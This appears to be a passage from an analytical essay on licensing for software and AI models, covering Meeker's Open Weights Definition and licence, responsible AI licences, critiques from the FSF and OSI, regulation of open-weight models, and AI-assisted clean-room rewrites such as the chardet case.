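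Elastic and Redis have since returned to open source without dropping their restrictive licences. Elastic added the AGPL as a third option in 2024, and Redis did the same with version 8 in May 2025. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, concluded from the response that the AGPL's main advantage over the SSPL was that people understood it. The promoters of the Commons Clause had rejected the AGPL in 2018 because it didn't stop cloud providers from reselling software. A provider can still charge for hosting Redis 8 under the AGPL as long as it shares any changes it makes.

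## Licensing AI models and the case for openness

AI models raise a more basic problem than the dispute between database companies and their cloud rivals over who could use source code, and for what. The most valuable part of a model, its weights, has no source code. Programmers write software in a language that other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it for the machine. Weights are a huge set of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model's output fits the data. Meeker told Stanford Law School that somebody she knows calls models "big piles of linear algebra".

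Meeker concluded that open-source licences are a poor fit for model weights. The introduction to her GitHub project, *Open Weights*, compares weights with source code under the four freedoms of free software. Anyone who has the weights can run them and pass on copies, but nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them, and the introduction calls studying and changing them "non-trivial, or functionally impossible". In *To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period*, a sponsor's opinion piece for the OSI from autumn 2023, she added that fixing a model takes training software, data and a training plan. Even then, reproducing the model exactly may be nearly impossible.

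She is right about studying weights but overstates the difficulty of changing them. Developers routinely fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on new data, and they don't need the original training data to do so. According to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, about 2.5 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, build on one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

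### The Open Weights Definition

In June 2023, Meeker announced a draft definition of open weights in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*. OSS Capital had put the draft on GitHub for comment. She cared less about its exact substance than about having a definition everybody could trust. She also wanted one soon, because developers and users were already choosing between models without it.

The definition had to specify what users may do and what the licensor must disclose. Meeker kept Freedom Zero and the open-source rule against discrimination for the terms of use. She thought disclosure was the hardest part. A program's licensor discloses the source code, but a model's licensor could be required to disclose the training software, the data or a description of the data. Each extra requirement disqualifies more of the models that people want to use. According to the Open Source Initiative,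 her definition clarifies how people may use and distribute the finished weights but leaves the process that produced them undisclosed.

Meeker's project has no copyleft licence and no plans for one. Its GitHub introduction says only that such licences "cannot translate well" to weights, probably because copyleft requires distributors to supply source code, and weights have none. A licence could still require fine-tuned versions to keep the original terms, as responsible AI licences (RAILs) do.

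An early copy of the introduction, also titled *Open Weights*, opposed leaving the definition to governments, partly because they might ban AI as "a threat to their power". The later text omits that remark and allows for changes if regulators reach a consensus.

### The companion licence

ScanCode LicenseDB has the full text of the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, which consists of four short clauses. A start-up might release a translation model under this licence, and a publisher might want to build a product on the model.

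The first clause, on scope, covers any model, software, data or other material that the licensor designates. The start-up can release its weights, training code and data under the same terms, but it doesn't have to release more than the weights.

The grant lets the publisher do anything that would otherwise infringe the start-up's intellectual property, including copyright, patents and trade secrets. This breadth is useful because the law has not settled how copyright applies to AI. The grant excludes the start-up's trademarks, as well as publicity rights, which protect people's names and likenesses. The start-up can also license only the rights it holds, so if the model reproduces passages from a novel in its training data, the licence does not cover the novelist's copyright. The clause refers to "that contributor's" rights, although the licence has not mentioned a contributor.

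Under the notices clause, the publisher may fine-tune the model and offer its version on terms of its choice. If the publisher passes on the start-up's original material, it must tell recipients that this material is available under the licence. It can either enclose a copy of the licence or refer to its web address, but the published text still has the placeholder "[URL TBD]" where the address should be, so enclosing a copy is the safe option.

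The last clause offers everything "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. It has a more awkward slip: it protects "the license" from liability instead of the licensor. A court would probably understand what the drafter meant, but a start-up giving away a model would want this clause to be right.

The licence has found little use, and there is no sign of a well-known model that uses it. The GitHub project has five contributors and no formal release. Besides ScanCode, the software company Wind River lists the text in its catalogue, as *The Model License*. Such catalogues help companies identify licences, and a listing doesn't show that anyone has released a model under one.

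Developers who wanted unrestricted terms mostly used ordinary software licences, even though these fit models poorly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 61.5 per cent of those used an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The remaining models, roughly a million, had no licence, which is a bigger practical problem for users than an imperfect licence.

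The term "open weights" is more widely used than Meeker's definition of it, but people use it in different senses. In January 2025 another group, the Open Source Alliance, published its own draft Open Weight Definition. Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, covered the launch without mentioning Meeker's. RedMonk describes tiers of openness in which "Open Weights AI" covers only models under OSI-approved licences, and "Weights Available AI" covers models with restricted uses. Meeker made the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, counts any model with downloadable weights as open-weight, including Meta's Llama, which has a restrictive licence.

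### Ethics and responsible AI licences

Meeker left privacy, human rights and rights clearance for training data out of the definition. She considered them important but thought they would take time to work out, and the GitHub introduction adds that licence terms don't address them easily. She encouraged others to write ethical licences and take part in making laws. Leaving ethics to legislators is consistent with Freedom Zero. Leaving out rights clearance is harder on users, because the publisher in the example could still face claims from authors, and the liability clause leaves that risk with the publisher.

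RAILs combine broad permissions, much like those of Apache 2.0, with a list of forbidden uses. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, anyone who releases a modified version must pass the list on. A company that fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot therefore has to include the same bans in its customers' terms. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids uses such as breaking the law and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime.

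*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gave the fuller case for such licences. It argues that legislation is slow while new models come out every month, and that developers know the faults of a particular model better than legislators do. An error-prone translation model may be harmless for holiday reading but dangerous for medical documents, so its developer could forbid medical use. Without such a licence, the developer might have to release the model with no restrictions or not release it at all. Companies have lawyers who check licence terms, so the bans may deter misuse even if nobody sues.

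In the 2025 count, 12.1 per cent of the licensed models had a RAIL or similar terms, including those of Llama and Google's Gemma. The number of such models had risen from about 45,000 in January 2024 to roughly 78,000, but their share had fallen from about a quarter. The same researchers found tools for checking whether users obey these licences "severely lacking". A scanner may detect that a company has a model but not what the company does with it. The RAIL Initiative suggests talking to the offender first, then asking the hosting site to remove the model, and going to court only in exceptional cases. This might work against a company that publishes a modified model without the bans, but it is much less likely to work against someone who runs the model privately to write fraudulent emails.

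The FSF rejected RAILs on principle in April 2026. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its argument at length. The FSF objects that the restrictions stop people from using a program for the common good and don't prevent developers from using these licences to exercise power over users. It also objects that RAILs don't require the release of training data, trained models and source code, which users need to control their own computing. To reduce injustice, it recommends more free software, strong copyleft and public support for tools that respect users' freedom. These measures could help people build better alternatives, but they wouldn't stop someone intent on harm. They also wouldn't lead to Meeker's licence, which has no copyleft and doesn't require the release of training data.

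Meeker does not mention RAIL in her 2023 announcement or her Stanford interview. Her closest link to it is a set of licence categories that Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, drew up with her input in June 2023. In *AI weights are not open "source"*, Sijbrandij (2023) classed RAIL as "ethical" and called the name OpenRAIL confusing because the licence restricts use. Although the wording is Sijbrandij's, it fits Meeker's insistence on accurate labels in the Commons Clause dispute.

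### Rights without transparency

The FSF's complaint about missing training data also applies to open weights, and the OSI makes a similar objection. Without the training code and details of the data, outsiders can't repeat the training or trace the source of a bias. The OSI accepts that weights alone may be enough for some low-stakes uses but considers them insufficient in fields such as healthcare and lending. Its definition of open source AI also requires the training code and the training data, or detailed information about the data if the law prevents its release.

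Meeker's argument for openness supports the OSI here. In the 2023 opinion piece, months after announcing her definition, she wrote that open source needs "one overarching quality: transparency". She argued that people should be able to know how an AI system works if it screens them for jobs or helps decide their prison sentence. Because the model itself is a black box, she added, they can only examine what went into it. A licence for the weights alone doesn't let them do that. In the Stanford interview she described open weights as openness in "licensing and rights", not in transparency or reproducibility. This distinction makes her definition coherent, but it also means that open weights provide little of the transparency she thinks trust depends on.

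The Linux Foundation later published a permissive licence called OpenMDW for the same purpose as Meeker's. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* supports the licence, arguing that software licences were not made for models, which combine code, data and weights under overlapping kinds of intellectual property. According to LexBlog, OpenMDW covers whichever of these components a developer includes but doesn't require the developer to release them all. Like Meeker's licence, it therefore doesn't answer the OSI's objection.

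Meeker took her case to a general audience in a 2023 talk at TEDAI, "Why we need open-source AI". According to TED's summary, she called AI companies' use of the "open source" label inconsistent and confusing, and urged a collaborative approach to development. By 2026 she could point to useful models with unrestricted licences, but she told Stanford that she knew of none she would call "fully open source", because the data was difficult to provide. One exception is GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists as fully open, with its code and data. Her statement is easier to defend if it is limited to widely used models, and she did say that releasing all the data was probably impossible for most models "that anybody cares about using".

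### Risk and government control

In August 2026 more than 230 companies signed a letter, posted by Microsoft (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It argues that such models can strengthen competition and American leadership in technology. When Stanford asked Meeker about the letter, she said openness was probably the right approach, but warned that she "might not be objective about this". She did not explain the remark, but OSS Capital's investments in companies that publish weights are one good reason for it.

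Meeker does not think open models are "inherently riskier" than closed ones. People used to blame open-source software for security problems that its openness had not caused, she said, and even the developers of the most advanced models don't always know what their models are doing. She also cited "Linus's law", the idea that bugs become easy to find when enough people look at the code. She accepts that the comparison with software is weak because, as she said in 2023, people can't read weights. She hopes that researchers will learn to interpret models, and thinks that open ones would then be the safest.

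The more serious objection is that a company loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. On its own servers, it can watch for misuse, block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded. Recipients can also fine-tune away a model's refusals, and people regularly publish "uncensored" versions of popular open models. One early RAIL tried to address part of the problem by requiring users to make reasonable efforts to adopt the latest version of the model, in case an earlier one proved to have a serious fault. Some developers complained about the burden of constant updates, and a later version of the licence dropped most of the clause. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that access to the weights is the more pressing concern because licence terms are so hard to enforce.

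Meeker answers that the risk comes from "the uncontrolled nature of it", not from openness. But publishing weights for anyone to download makes a model both open and uncontrolled. Her claim is reasonable for hidden faults, which closed models have too, but it doesn't address the objection about deliberate misuse. That objection grows stronger as open models improve, and she says some are starting to rival those of the big American providers.

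Meeker regards central control as a choice for society with no single right answer, but she would "probably lean on the side of no". She fears that detailed government control would hamper the technology and bring surveillance. These drawbacks would have to be weighed against the harm a particular model could do, which she doesn't estimate.

Meeker hopes that regulators will treat open and closed models differently. Many regulatory frameworks don't yet, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The European Union's AI Act does so in part. It exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

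Her firmest proposal is that governments should use only open models, because taxpayers pay for these systems and the decisions made with them affect people's lives and should be fair. She had argued in 2023 that voters should be able to demand this. The proposal is narrower than regulating every model, and governments could impose it through their own purchasing. However, she leaves governments to define "open", and one that asked only for open weights still couldn't tell a defendant why a model had recommended a longer sentence.

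### Rewriting software with AI

AI also gives companies a new way around copyleft. Copyright doesn't protect what software does, so a company that doesn't want to comply with the GPL can replace a GPL-licensed program with one it writes itself. In the traditional method, called a "clean room", one team studies the original and writes a specification of what the software should do with each input. A second team, which has no access to the original code, writes a new program from the specification. If the new program has bugs, the first team may confirm what the specification requires but may not suggest fixes, since it could accidentally pass on original code.

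Few companies can spare two teams, and when the original code is public they can't prove that the second team never saw it. Meeker (2025), in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, suggested replacing one or both teams with AI, under human supervision. For open-source software, she was most interested in having AI write the specification. For proprietary software, she preferred to have it write the new program, because most models have not trained on secret code. She expected people to do much of the debugging. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, reported that coding agents could do a version of the whole process in hours.

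A coding model was probably trained on almost all public code, including the program it is being used to replace, so it might copy that program. Meeker thinks that a model trained on enough material is unlikely to repeat any one source. Copying is still possible, though, so the company should compare the new code with the old.

Dan Blanchard made such a comparison in March 2026, when he released an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, a widely used Python library that detects text encodings, and changed its licence from the LGPL to MIT. Reed Smith's *Clean Room Coding in the Age of AI* reports that the rewrite took roughly five days and that its code was less than 1.3 per cent similar to the original. Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet, objected that the rewrite was not a clean-room one, since Blanchard had maintained the old code for more than a decade. Richard Fontana, who had criticised the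 Commons Clause, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified copied material in the new version. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thought Fontana was probably right about copyright.

Some open-source advocates fear that companies will now rewrite any copyleft program. Meeker replies that copyleft has been declining for two decades as developers choose permissive licences, and that avoiding it is rarely worth the trouble. A company that rewrites Linux has to maintain its own version, and she cites a Linux Foundation estimate that private versions of open-source projects cost an average of $258,000 per release cycle. This cost argument may weaken if AI makes maintenance cheaper too. It also doesn't apply to chardet, where the rewrite became the project's next official release. Meeker does expect rewriting to undermine one business model, the MySQL model of selling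 exceptions to the GPL, because customers won't pay for an exception if they can cheaply replace the program.
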